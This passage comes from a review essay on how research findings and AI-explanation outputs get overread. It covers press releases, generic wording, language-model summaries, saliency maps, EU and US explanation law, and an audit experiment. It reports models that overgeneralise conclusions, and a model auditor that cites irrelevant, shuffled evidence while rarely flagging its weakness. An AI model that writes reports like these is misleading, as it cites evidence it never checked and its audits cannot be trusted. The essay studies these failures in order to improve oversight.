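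The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that press releases caused the exaggerated news. A press officer and a journalist may each be tempted to exaggerate the same finding, or a scientist may make the same bold claim to both. Copying is still a likely explanation, since journalists with little time rely heavily on press releases.

Sumner and colleagues found little sign that press officers lose coverage by issuing accurate releases. For causal claims, 57 per cent of exaggerated releases and 50 per cent of the others led to at least one news story, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few releases contained caveats, and those that did were no less likely to get coverage. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, later reported an improvement, though the earlier research may not have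 been the reason.

*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) found that journalists tended to report findings from abstracts with less certainty than the papers did, but overstated findings that the papers discussed in their limitations sections. A caveat in that section may therefore not stop journalists from overstating the finding it accompanies.

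AI publicity may follow a different pattern. Harvard's headline about saliency maps for chest X-rays, for example, kept the main caution. AI companies also announce many results in their own blog posts, so a tool's builders may write the publicity themselves. The closest equivalent to applying a mouse study to people is probably applying a result from a small language model to a large one. Researchers could use Sumner and colleagues' method to check AI publicity for this kind of extrapolation, but they can't assume the same percentages apply.

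### Sentences that give no quantity

A claim can also become stronger without anyone changing a word. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" omits how many patients benefit, and which ones. Linguists call such a sentence a generic, and readers can take it to be about some, most or all cases. Scientists often use generics to report results from small or unrepresentative samples.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might", and participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale. They rated the generics as applying more widely than the other versions. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical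 researchers 0.48 points lower. A scientist may therefore write a generic without realising that the public will read it more broadly than intended.

Language models rated the generics higher than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 0.53 points. Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a typical positive result. Of the human participants, 64 per cent chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6 per cent chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 per cent of the time, often because it sounded confident and was easy to understand. DeepSeek's choices were closer to those of the human participants.

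The study did not cover conclusions about AI, but AI researchers use generics too, as in the title *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A specialist may already know the limits that the title omits, but an official who sees only the title has no way to know them.

### Summaries by language models

A chatbot's summary may leave out caveats that were in the original text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it was a generic statement, described the result in the present tense or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts they used, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table gives the number of summaries with a broad conclusion, first with a simple request and then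 with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The study's best-known result is that the first three models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. These figures are increases over the original abstracts, 20 of which were already broad. DeepSeek produced 46 broad summaries, 26 more than the abstracts, and Llama produced 93, which is 73 more. Across the models tested with both prompts, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

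A broad conclusion isn't necessarily wrong, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence justified it. One abstract said that drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT made a small change, to "does not significantly increase". Another paper reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", dropping the doses, the time limit and the comparison.

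The team also compared three models with experts who summarise medical articles for doctors. The odds ratio for drawing a broad conclusion was 4.85, which the abstract describes as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not the same as probability. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 83 per cent of the models' summaries did, which is only 1.7 times as many. The result is also weak evidence of how models compare with university press officers, who may exaggerate more than these experts.

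Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item about the study, repeats the "nearly five times" figure. It also says that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 per cent of cases, although the study measured broader conclusions, not inaccurate ones. The press office isn't responsible for all of this, since the "five times" figure came from the study's own abstract.

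The newest of these models date from early 2025, and far stronger ones have replaced them. Tests from 2026 use different tasks and give mixed results. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three models summarised or revised clinical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". With an ordinary prompt, they kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time, and turned about two in five of the diagnoses they retained into definite statements. A more careful prompt helped slightly in this test.

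Models that do their own research can also cite the wrong source for a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real references that GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. An AI judge rated 37.4 per cent as supporting the claim, 46.7 per cent as partly supporting it and 15.9 per cent as the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6 per cent.

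Models can also be good at catching these errors. *ScientistCrew* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that writes and checks papers. To test it, the builders pointed some citations at the wrong paper and widened some claims beyond their evidence. In three repetitions, the system's auditors found every planted error and flagged only two unaltered claims. Planted errors may be easier to spot than ordinary ones, but models could still help readers notice when a summary has dropped a caveat.

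### Documents written for decision-makers

Official reports and court documents also cite research, and their readers are even less likely to look up the sources. In *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)*, Marcus, Monaghan and colleagues used Cobb and colleagues' method to check all 154 citations to peer-reviewed studies in a US government report on children's health. They had earlier checked briefs in which the American Psychological Association explained research to courts.

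| Documents | Accurate | Missing context | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology articles | 81.2% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| Briefs to courts | 72.8% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Government health report | 48.7% | 31.2% | 20.1% |

The government report contradicted some of the sources it cited. It said that removing the tonsils and adenoids of children with sleep apnoea had "conferred no benefit in trials", but the study it cited had found improvements in sleep, behaviour and general health. Other citations left out context that readers needed. The report argued that food safety rules were a burden on small producers, but did not mention that its source was a study of the Romanian meat industry.

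This report isn't typical of government documents, since it had already drawn criticism for citing studies that did not exist. The court briefs may better show how careful professionals write for people outside their field. Outright errors were slightly rarer in the briefs than in psychology articles, but missing context was about twice as common. The Association's writers seem to have reported the findings mostly correctly but left out qualifications, and a judge who doesn't know the research would find those omissions particularly hard to notice.

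## Why do readers who see the caveats still overread?

Readers can't take account of a caveat they never see, but showing it to them may not be enough to prevent overreading. In experiments, people, including some who work with machine learning, have misread analysis tools even with the documentation in front of them. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but only some have much evidence behind them.

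### Data scientists with a tutorial

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11 data scientists at a large technology company examined a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person had either SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction, or a tool that displayed a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. Everyone also had a printed tutorial that outlined the mathematics and explained the charts.

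The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 people expressed any doubt about this. One commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, people noticed 2.5 of six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

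The team then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with labels rearranged to make the least important inputs look the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others did, but found the explanations about as reasonable and the model about as ready for use. Roughly two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. For each type of chart, no more than 6 per cent could say accurately what the scores measured, and about half didn't understand them at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions.

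All participants had access to a tutorial, so the study can't show how much it helped. The tutorial also explained what the scores mean, which is different from warning about their limits. But the results show that people can have an explanation of the scores and still not absorb it. Some relied on the tool's reputation instead, including one participant who reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

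### Does it help to see how a model works?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether showing people a model's workings helps them catch its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula, which in most of the experiments added $350,000 for every bathroom.

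People who saw the model's formula, which had two inputs, were better at predicting the model's prices but no better at catching its mistakes. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't.

In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, the harmful effect returned, except among people who saw a notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the formula distracted people from the apartment. The notice's effect fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a notice that points directly at the problem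 would help almost anyone.

### Heat maps and the feeling of understanding

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, gave 166 people, mostly graduates in information technology, one of three kinds of saliency map: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, or LIME, which alters parts of an image and records how the output changes. Participants read an explanation of the maps and had to pass a short test on it. Afterwards, 96 per cent agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier.

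They then used the maps to estimate how often the classifier was right about various kinds of object. Their estimates were wrong by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with guided backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Although Grad-CAM was the most useful, the three groups reported similar trust and satisfaction. A person's satisfaction with a map may therefore be a poor guide to how useful it is. This is a problem for studies that rely on such ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave them enough information to understand the model's decision.

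Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so they couldn't tell whether any of the maps helped. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a small study that compared experts' accuracy with and without saliency maps. Accuracy was 75 per cent without them and 81.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper describes the result as "indicating that the additional information provided by saliency maps aids decision-making", which overstates it, then says in the next sentence that the sample was too small to show statistical significance.

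### Explanations written by language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictitious AI model. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources or both. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

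| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

In a study of 308 people, explanations made participants more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped them reject wrong answers, although 189 participants never opened one. Participants also noticed some warning signs, agreeing with 70 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it was consistent.

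An explanation can give good reasons for an answer without describing how the model reached it. In a separate study of 16 people, Kim and colleagues found that nine thought ChatGPT's responses at least partly explained how it had reached its answers. Three others, all of whom knew a lot about language models, strongly disagreed.

Many newer models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, which looks more like a record of how they reached the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in this reasoning influence later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. Then they asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when removed. People chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent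 for guessing. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a detectable difference.

In one example, the model was working out how far a man runs, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the earlier one that gave the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". It may simply have taken the same steps in a different order. The study is good evidence that people can't predict how a model uses its own text from one sentence to the next, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand why it reached its final answer.

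Readers also find it hard to notice what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read reasoning with deliberate errors, and omissions were the hardest kind to detect. People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who read reasoning without errors. Trust correlated mostly with whether people agreed with the model's verdict.

### Do pictures persuade?

Kaur and colleagues concluded that the mere existence of charts led some people to trust the tools too much, but their survey couldn't test this because it had no group without charts. The psychologists David McCabe and Alan Castel tested a similar idea with brain images. They reported in 2008 that people saw more scientific merit in descriptions of brain research with a brain image than in those with a bar graph or no picture. *Empirical neuroenchantment* calls their study "seminal".

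*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications of an earlier experiment, with 1,971 people. Participants read a news article on using brain scans to detect lies, with or without a picture of a brain, and rated their agreement with its conclusion from 1 to 4. In the original experiment, the picture raised agreement by 0.26 points. When Michael and colleagues combined the original data with their own, the estimate fell to 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

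By then, other researchers had made far stronger claims than McCabe and Castel. A paper in a medical journal said that brain images "can be extremely misleading", and another concluded that "clearly people are too easily convinced". These researchers had overread a finding about how easily people are misled, although Michael and colleagues say that McCabe and Castel did not overstate it.

Pictures may still influence readers in some settings. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found no effect in four experiments but found one in a fifth, where people could compare a brain image directly with other ways of showing the data.

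Words about the brain have a clearer effect. Michael and colleagues also repeated a study in which people rated bad explanations of psychological findings, and found that adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, people could generally pick the better of two explanations, but not when only the worse one mentioned neuroscience. This happened even when the neuroscience contained no jargon.

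These results are a good reason not to assume that a heat map makes a claim more convincing just because it is a picture. They don't show that heat maps are harmless, because a heat map on a medical scan looks like evidence about that patient, whereas the brain image had no bearing on whether the article was right.

Doctors don't always believe a heat map. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lesion that an AI system identified correctly. Seven of eight radiologists thought the system's heat map highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of a benign lesion. This was one case, chosen because it was controversial, and the doctors might have rejected the answer even without the map. But if they judged the answer by the map, they were using a poor guide. In *Can saliency maps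 flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found that adding saliency maps to the model's own confidence barely improved error detection on chest X-rays.

### Names that promise too much

In a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. Someone who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what they need to prove. McDermott suggested that they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

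The same complaint applies to several current terms. "Attention" suggests that a model concentrates on a word, but the attention weights can't show that. Blei and colleagues disclaimed the ordinary meaning of "topic" in a footnote, but readers see the word far more often than the footnote. A "truth direction" may partly reflect what people commonly believe rather than what is true. Levy and colleagues note that "reasoning text" is also a suggestive name, and *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that such text can make users too confident because it implies a rigorous process.

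These names plausibly encourage overreading, but none of the experiments above compared the same finding under two names. The neuroscience studies show that irrelevant words can make an explanation more appealing, but they added information rather than just renaming something. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closer when they labelled the same price predictions as a "Model" or a "Human Expert" prediction. The label made no detectable difference to how closely people followed the predictions. However, those people saw a dozen predictions and could judge their quality, while an official who reads that researchers have found a model's "truth direction" may have little besides the name to judge the finding by.

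### Distance from the work

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed another explanation in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. He suggested that the people who produce technical knowledge are often unsure of it because they know how it was made. People who use the knowledge but didn't produce it are more certain, and outsiders who oppose the technology are the most doubtful. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among users the "certainty trough".

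The history of METR's chart partly fits this pattern, since one of its authors trusted the exact scores less than many readers did. But builders can be overconfident too, as Bolukbasi and colleagues were about their treated word embeddings.

Two studies offer some indirect support. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. The correlations were only −0.17 and −0.27 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), though Kaur and colleagues describe these relationships as strong. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024) found that irrelevant neuroscience mostly swayed people with less expertise.

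However, expertise differs from closeness to the work, and all of Kaur and colleagues' participants, even the most experienced, were users of the tools. To test MacKenzie's idea properly, researchers would have to ask a tool's builders and its users how certain each group is of the same finding.

### Who benefits from a clear answer?

Authors, vendors and officials can all have reasons to prefer a strong conclusion. A paper that claims to explain a model may attract more attention than one that reports a correlation. A company selling an explanation tool has little reason to dwell on what the tool can't explain. An official with a deadline may find it easier to accept a weak explanation than to report that nobody knows how a system works.

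These motives are plausible, but there is less evidence that they cause overreading. Greenberg found distorted citations in grant applications. This shows that exaggeration occurs where people stand to gain, but it doesn't show that the prospect of gain caused it. Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggerated press releases won more coverage, so the rewards for exaggerating may be smaller than people expect.

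People also overread when they have nothing obvious to gain from it. Kaur and colleagues gave their survey participants a $20 gift card whatever they thought of the model, and most still favoured deploying it. Levy and colleagues paid bonuses to the highest scorers, and the average score was still close to chance. Neither study varied the rewards, so neither can show how much worse the misreading might become if a sale or promotion depended on it.

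## What happens when laws and audits rely on explanations?

In most of the experiments on overreading, the explanation came from someone with no stake in the reader's decision. A bank that refuses a loan has a stake, because the customer may use its explanation to challenge the refusal. European and American law both require organisations to explain some such decisions, but the main provisions don't specify how to check that an explanation is right.

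### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places many of its duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these systems, including ones used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. The others are products, or safety components of products, that EU product law already covers.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must also supply instructions that give the system's purpose and tested accuracy, with caveats about any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks.

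Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their output, but it doesn't define "sufficiently". It also requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency without giving a standard for what is appropriate. The instructions for use must cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The article doesn't specify whether a provider must supply a saliency map, a SHAP chart or any other explanation of individual outputs.

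Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right covers decisions based on most Annex III systems if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

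The article doesn't define a main element or specify how the deployer should identify one. It also doesn't require the deployer to mention the system's accuracy, so the caveats that a provider must give a bank under Article 13 may never reach the bank's customer. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, a more demanding test than the article's wording.

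In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 13 along with most other duties for high-risk systems. Lawmakers said they did this because the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
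| Article 13, for systems covered by product law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment didn't postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But few people may be able to use the new right yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Operators of systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless those systems later change significantly. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines that cover Article 13, which may clarify some of that article's undefined terms.

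### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, a federal rule, already requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", according to the text quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. This is more precise than the European wording because it rules out at least one uninformative answer. But the quoted passage doesn't define "principal" or explain how to find the principal reasons when a model combines hundreds of inputs.

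The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, published a circular in 2022 about refusals based on complex algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) addressed how lenders that use AI should treat the bureau's sample forms for refusal notices. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the first circular among them, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second.

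Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the regulation, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

### When the two sides have opposing interests

A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank whose customer suspects discrimination may prefer an explanation that gives the customer nothing to contest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. They argue that research on explanation methods mostly assumes cooperation, while the legal debate is mostly about people with opposing interests.

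The argument covers methods that explain a decision after a model has made it, such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Several explanations usually fit the same decision, so a bank can choose whichever suits it without writing anything false.

Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every €1,000 of income and 10 points for living in certain postcodes, and lends to anyone with at least 40 points. An applicant who earns €30,000 and lives elsewhere gets 30 points. The lender can truthfully write that the applicant would have received the loan with €10,000 more income. It could also write that the applicant would have received it by living in one of those postcodes, but then the applicant might ask whether the postcodes stand in for ethnicity.

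A lender still has this choice when using SHAP. For a model that adds up points, SHAP's score for an input is the applicant's points for that input minus the average in a comparison group, and the lender can choose the group.

| Comparison group | Average income | Share in favoured postcodes | SHAP score for income | SHAP score for postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | €45,000 | 40% | −15 | −4 |
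| Successful applicants with similar incomes | €33,000 | 100% | −3 | −10 |

The main reason for the refusal is income in one comparison and postcode in the other, and the arithmetic is correct in both. A rule that requires the "principal reason" doesn't determine which one to report unless it also specifies the comparison.

This lender could publish its whole points system, and applicants would see both reasons for themselves. A bank with a complex model can't offer anything so easy to read. Bordt and colleagues argue that such a bank also has many more ways to influence an explanation, and that outsiders won't be able to detect them.

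An examiner acting for the customer might test the explanation, but according to Bordt and colleagues, this can show at best that the explanation is consistent with the decision. Both of the lender's letters would pass that test. An examiner who can run the model hardly needs the explanation, because changing only the postcode and rerunning it would show directly that the address made the difference.

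Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations produced after a decision are unsuitable for their legal purpose. They also accept that no rule can completely force a company with a black-box model to act in the public interest. Leaving the company no discretion would require banning such models in favour of ones that people can read directly.

The argument shows that banks have a motive and an opportunity to mislead, but not how often they do so. Banks' interests also partly overlap with their customers'. A lender loses business when it turns away someone who could easily qualify next year, so it may be glad to tell that person what to change. It has no such reason to reveal that its model discriminates, so the objection is hardest to answer in those cases.

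The AI Act was still a draft when Bordt and colleagues were writing, and they thought its version of Article 13 required transparency but arguably not explanations in the computer scientist's sense. Article 86 now entitles people to an explanation from the organisation whose decision they may want to contest, so the objection applies more directly to the final Act than it did to the draft.

### A warning from a government agency

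Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) raised similar concerns in a January 2025 white paper. The agency's summary, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), describes explanation methods as beneficial for research and for improving models in industry, but calls their secure and reliable use in assessing AI products, and in digital consumer protection, "questionable".

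Explanation methods can disagree about the same decision, and people can manipulate the explanations. Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a short article from a German technology association, reports both problems but presents them as "challenges" for a technology that is crucial for trust. A reader of that article might not realise that the agency doubted whether assessors should rely on these methods at all.

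The BSI wanted to reach experts on the committees working out how to apply the AI Act in practice. They are a sensible audience because their standards could define what Article 13 leaves undefined. If a standard accepted a heat map as proof of transparency, providers could comply by producing one, whether or not it showed what the model relied on.

### Explanations as one kind of evidence

Auditors can still use an explanation well if they treat it as a lead, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with their classifier of doctors and nurses. An auditor with access to a lender's model could do the same with a SHAP chart, choosing the comparison group independently and then changing the inputs that look suspicious. The lender's preferences would then matter much less because the auditor controls the test.

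Auditors may also need to see inside a model. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that "black-box" access, which only lets auditors give a model inputs and read its outputs, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. For example, a model's activations may contain traces of something its answers don't reveal. But auditors who receive activations, features and probe scores still have to work out which of them are relevant to their question.

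### Six hundred audit reports

In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested what happens when a language model receives this kind of evidence and writes the audit report. Yoo used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. For each report, the model read a passage from a law or other policy document and had to identify who was obliged to do what, quote the relevant words and cite supporting evidence. The 60 passages came from 11 documents, including the EU AI Act and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms.

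The internal evidence came from another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the same passages. For each passage, Yoo kept the instructions the same and varied only the evidence, so the auditor wrote ten reports per passage, 600 in all.

| Evidence | What the auditor received with the passage |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing further |
| Surface | Sentences picked out for words such as "risk" and "compliance", with notes |
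| Features | Sparse autoencoder features from Gemma, with labels that people had revised |
| Raw feature labels | Software-written labels, without the revision or surrounding context |
| Logit lens | Words that Gemma's intermediate layers leaned towards |
| Steering | Changes in Gemma's predictions after a push towards obligations and risk |
| Activation descriptions | Short guesses in plain language, based on the feature labels |
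| Combined internal | Features, logit lens, steering and activation descriptions |
| Hybrid | Surface and combined internal evidence |
| Shuffled | Combined internal evidence from a different passage |

The shuffled package was a control. It looked like an ordinary package, but its evidence came from another passage, and nobody told the auditor. If the auditor checked whether evidence was relevant, it should have cited much less of the evidence in this package than in an ordinary one.

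Reports based on surface evidence contained 3.87 citations on average, and reports based on combined internal evidence contained 10.13. Reports based on the shuffled package contained almost as many, 9.65, so the auditor evidently cited evidence without establishing that it concerned the passage. Package size probably explains some of the increase from surface to combined evidence, since the surface package held about three items and the combined package about 20.

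Five reviewers helped judge the results. Before anyone saw the reports, they wrote reference answers using only the passages. They then scored the reports for four of the evidence packages on a scale of 1 to 5. "Grounding" is how well a report ties its main claims to words in the passage. "Misuse" covers overreading the internal evidence, citing too much of it or relying on irrelevant items, so a lower score is better.

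| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Combined internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports based on combined internal evidence were about as correct as those based on surface evidence, but they were worse grounded for 53 of the 60 passages and better grounded for none. One passage, from the Chinese rules, contained a duty of confidentiality for inspectors and a right to complain about violations. Given only internal evidence, the auditor found the duty but missed the right.

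With the hybrid package, it found both. Hybrid reports were the most useful across all the passages, which supports combining explanations with other evidence. But the gain over surface reports was modest, with hybrid reports more useful for 17 passages, tied for 40 and less useful for three, while misuse rose for all 60. The hybrid package was also the largest, so Yoo cautions that the result doesn't prove that the surface evidence kept the auditor focused on the text.

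### Plausible reports with the wrong evidence

In the shuffled condition, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The auditor could still read the passage, so it often reached a sensible conclusion but supported it with evidence about something else. For the Chinese passage, its description of the confidentiality duty was partly correct, but it cited evidence about transparency from another case. Someone who checked only whether the conclusion sounded right could approve such a report.

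Every shuffled report received the maximum score for misuse, so the 39 are those that got the passage mostly right. The wrong evidence also lowered correctness, which fell for 54 of the 60 passages compared with surface evidence and rose for none.

The packages included caveats. For example, feature entries came with one, and the activation descriptions were labeled as substitutes for the output of a validated tool. The instructions also told the auditor to treat evidence items only as hypotheses or pointers, to cite an item only if it directly supported a finding, and not to make causal claims from one tool. Each report had a place for warnings about claims that readers shouldn't overstate. Yet only three of the 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak, and only one named an internal tool.

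The readable labels seem to have been especially easy to cite. The auditor cited 93.2 per cent of the available feature entries in the combined package, compared with 33.9 per cent of the logit lens entries and about 3 per cent of the steering entries. In the shuffled package, where the features belonged to another passage, it cited 95.9 per cent of them. A broad label such as "transparency" or "accountability" can seem relevant to almost any AI law.

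Yoo also used activation patching to look for parts of Gemma that affected its answers to simple questions about legal wording. For questions about how binding a rule was, patching one layer restored about 20 per cent of the model's lost preference for the right answer, but the effect did not replicate when the same questions were asked in a different prompt format. For questions about who held authority, no part of the model passed the test. The reports therefore cited much broader labels than the causal evidence supported.

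It is harder to tell whether the caveats helped. On a subset of 20 passages, reports based on raw feature labels scored 1.25 for grounding, compared with 3.15 for reports based on features with revised labels and their surrounding context. The difference can't be credited to the caveats, because people had also improved the labels and added context, and no condition removed only the caveats.

### How far the experiment carries

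The auditor and the model it received evidence about were both small, and far more capable models are now available. A stronger auditor might notice that evidence about transparency doesn't belong with a passage about confidentiality. Yoo tested only one auditor model, Qwen, so the size of the effect could be specific to it.

No human auditors took part. The five reviewers marked the reports but never had to write one from the evidence packages, and the experiment didn't test whether the shuffled reports would fool anyone. In other studies, people who work in machine learning have accepted faulty charts, so it's plausible that some auditors would be fooled, but a professional who has to sign the report may check more carefully.

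The scores are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers scored the same reports on 20 passages, their agreement was 0.88 for misuse but only 0.25 for correctness (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Their correctness scores were within a point 91 per cent of the time, but a single point can decide whether a report counts among the 39, so the true number could be noticeably higher or lower.

Internal evidence was also unlikely to help with this task, because the policy passage already contains the answer and Gemma's internal processing doesn't determine what a law means. But when an auditor wants to know whether a model is hiding something, the model's answers may be false and its activations may be the best evidence available. Yoo says the results shouldn't be used to rank internal tools for every kind of audit. The results also don't justify denying auditors access to models.

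The shuffled test is worth repeating wherever a language model helps write audits. An audit team can give its software the evidence from another case and read the resulting report. If that report cites the evidence as often as the real one does, the number of citations in the real report is no sign that the evidence supports its conclusions.

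## Which ways of stating limits change what readers conclude?

Yoo's experiment couldn't show whether the caveats in the evidence packages helped the auditor. Researchers in health news, official statistics, climate science, drug advertising and criminal justice have tested how the wording of limits affects human readers. Readers usually noticed when a writer expressed doubt. In the studies that asked them for a decision, cautious wording often didn't change what they decided unless it came with numbers to compare or made the claim plainly weaker.

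### Caveats in science news

In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019), Bott, Bratton and colleagues gave people short health stories, some of which ended with a caveat. One story reported that extra testosterone reduces empathy. Its general caveat was that the scientists wanted more research before generalising. A more specific version added that the task was simple and left out some aspects of "mind reading".

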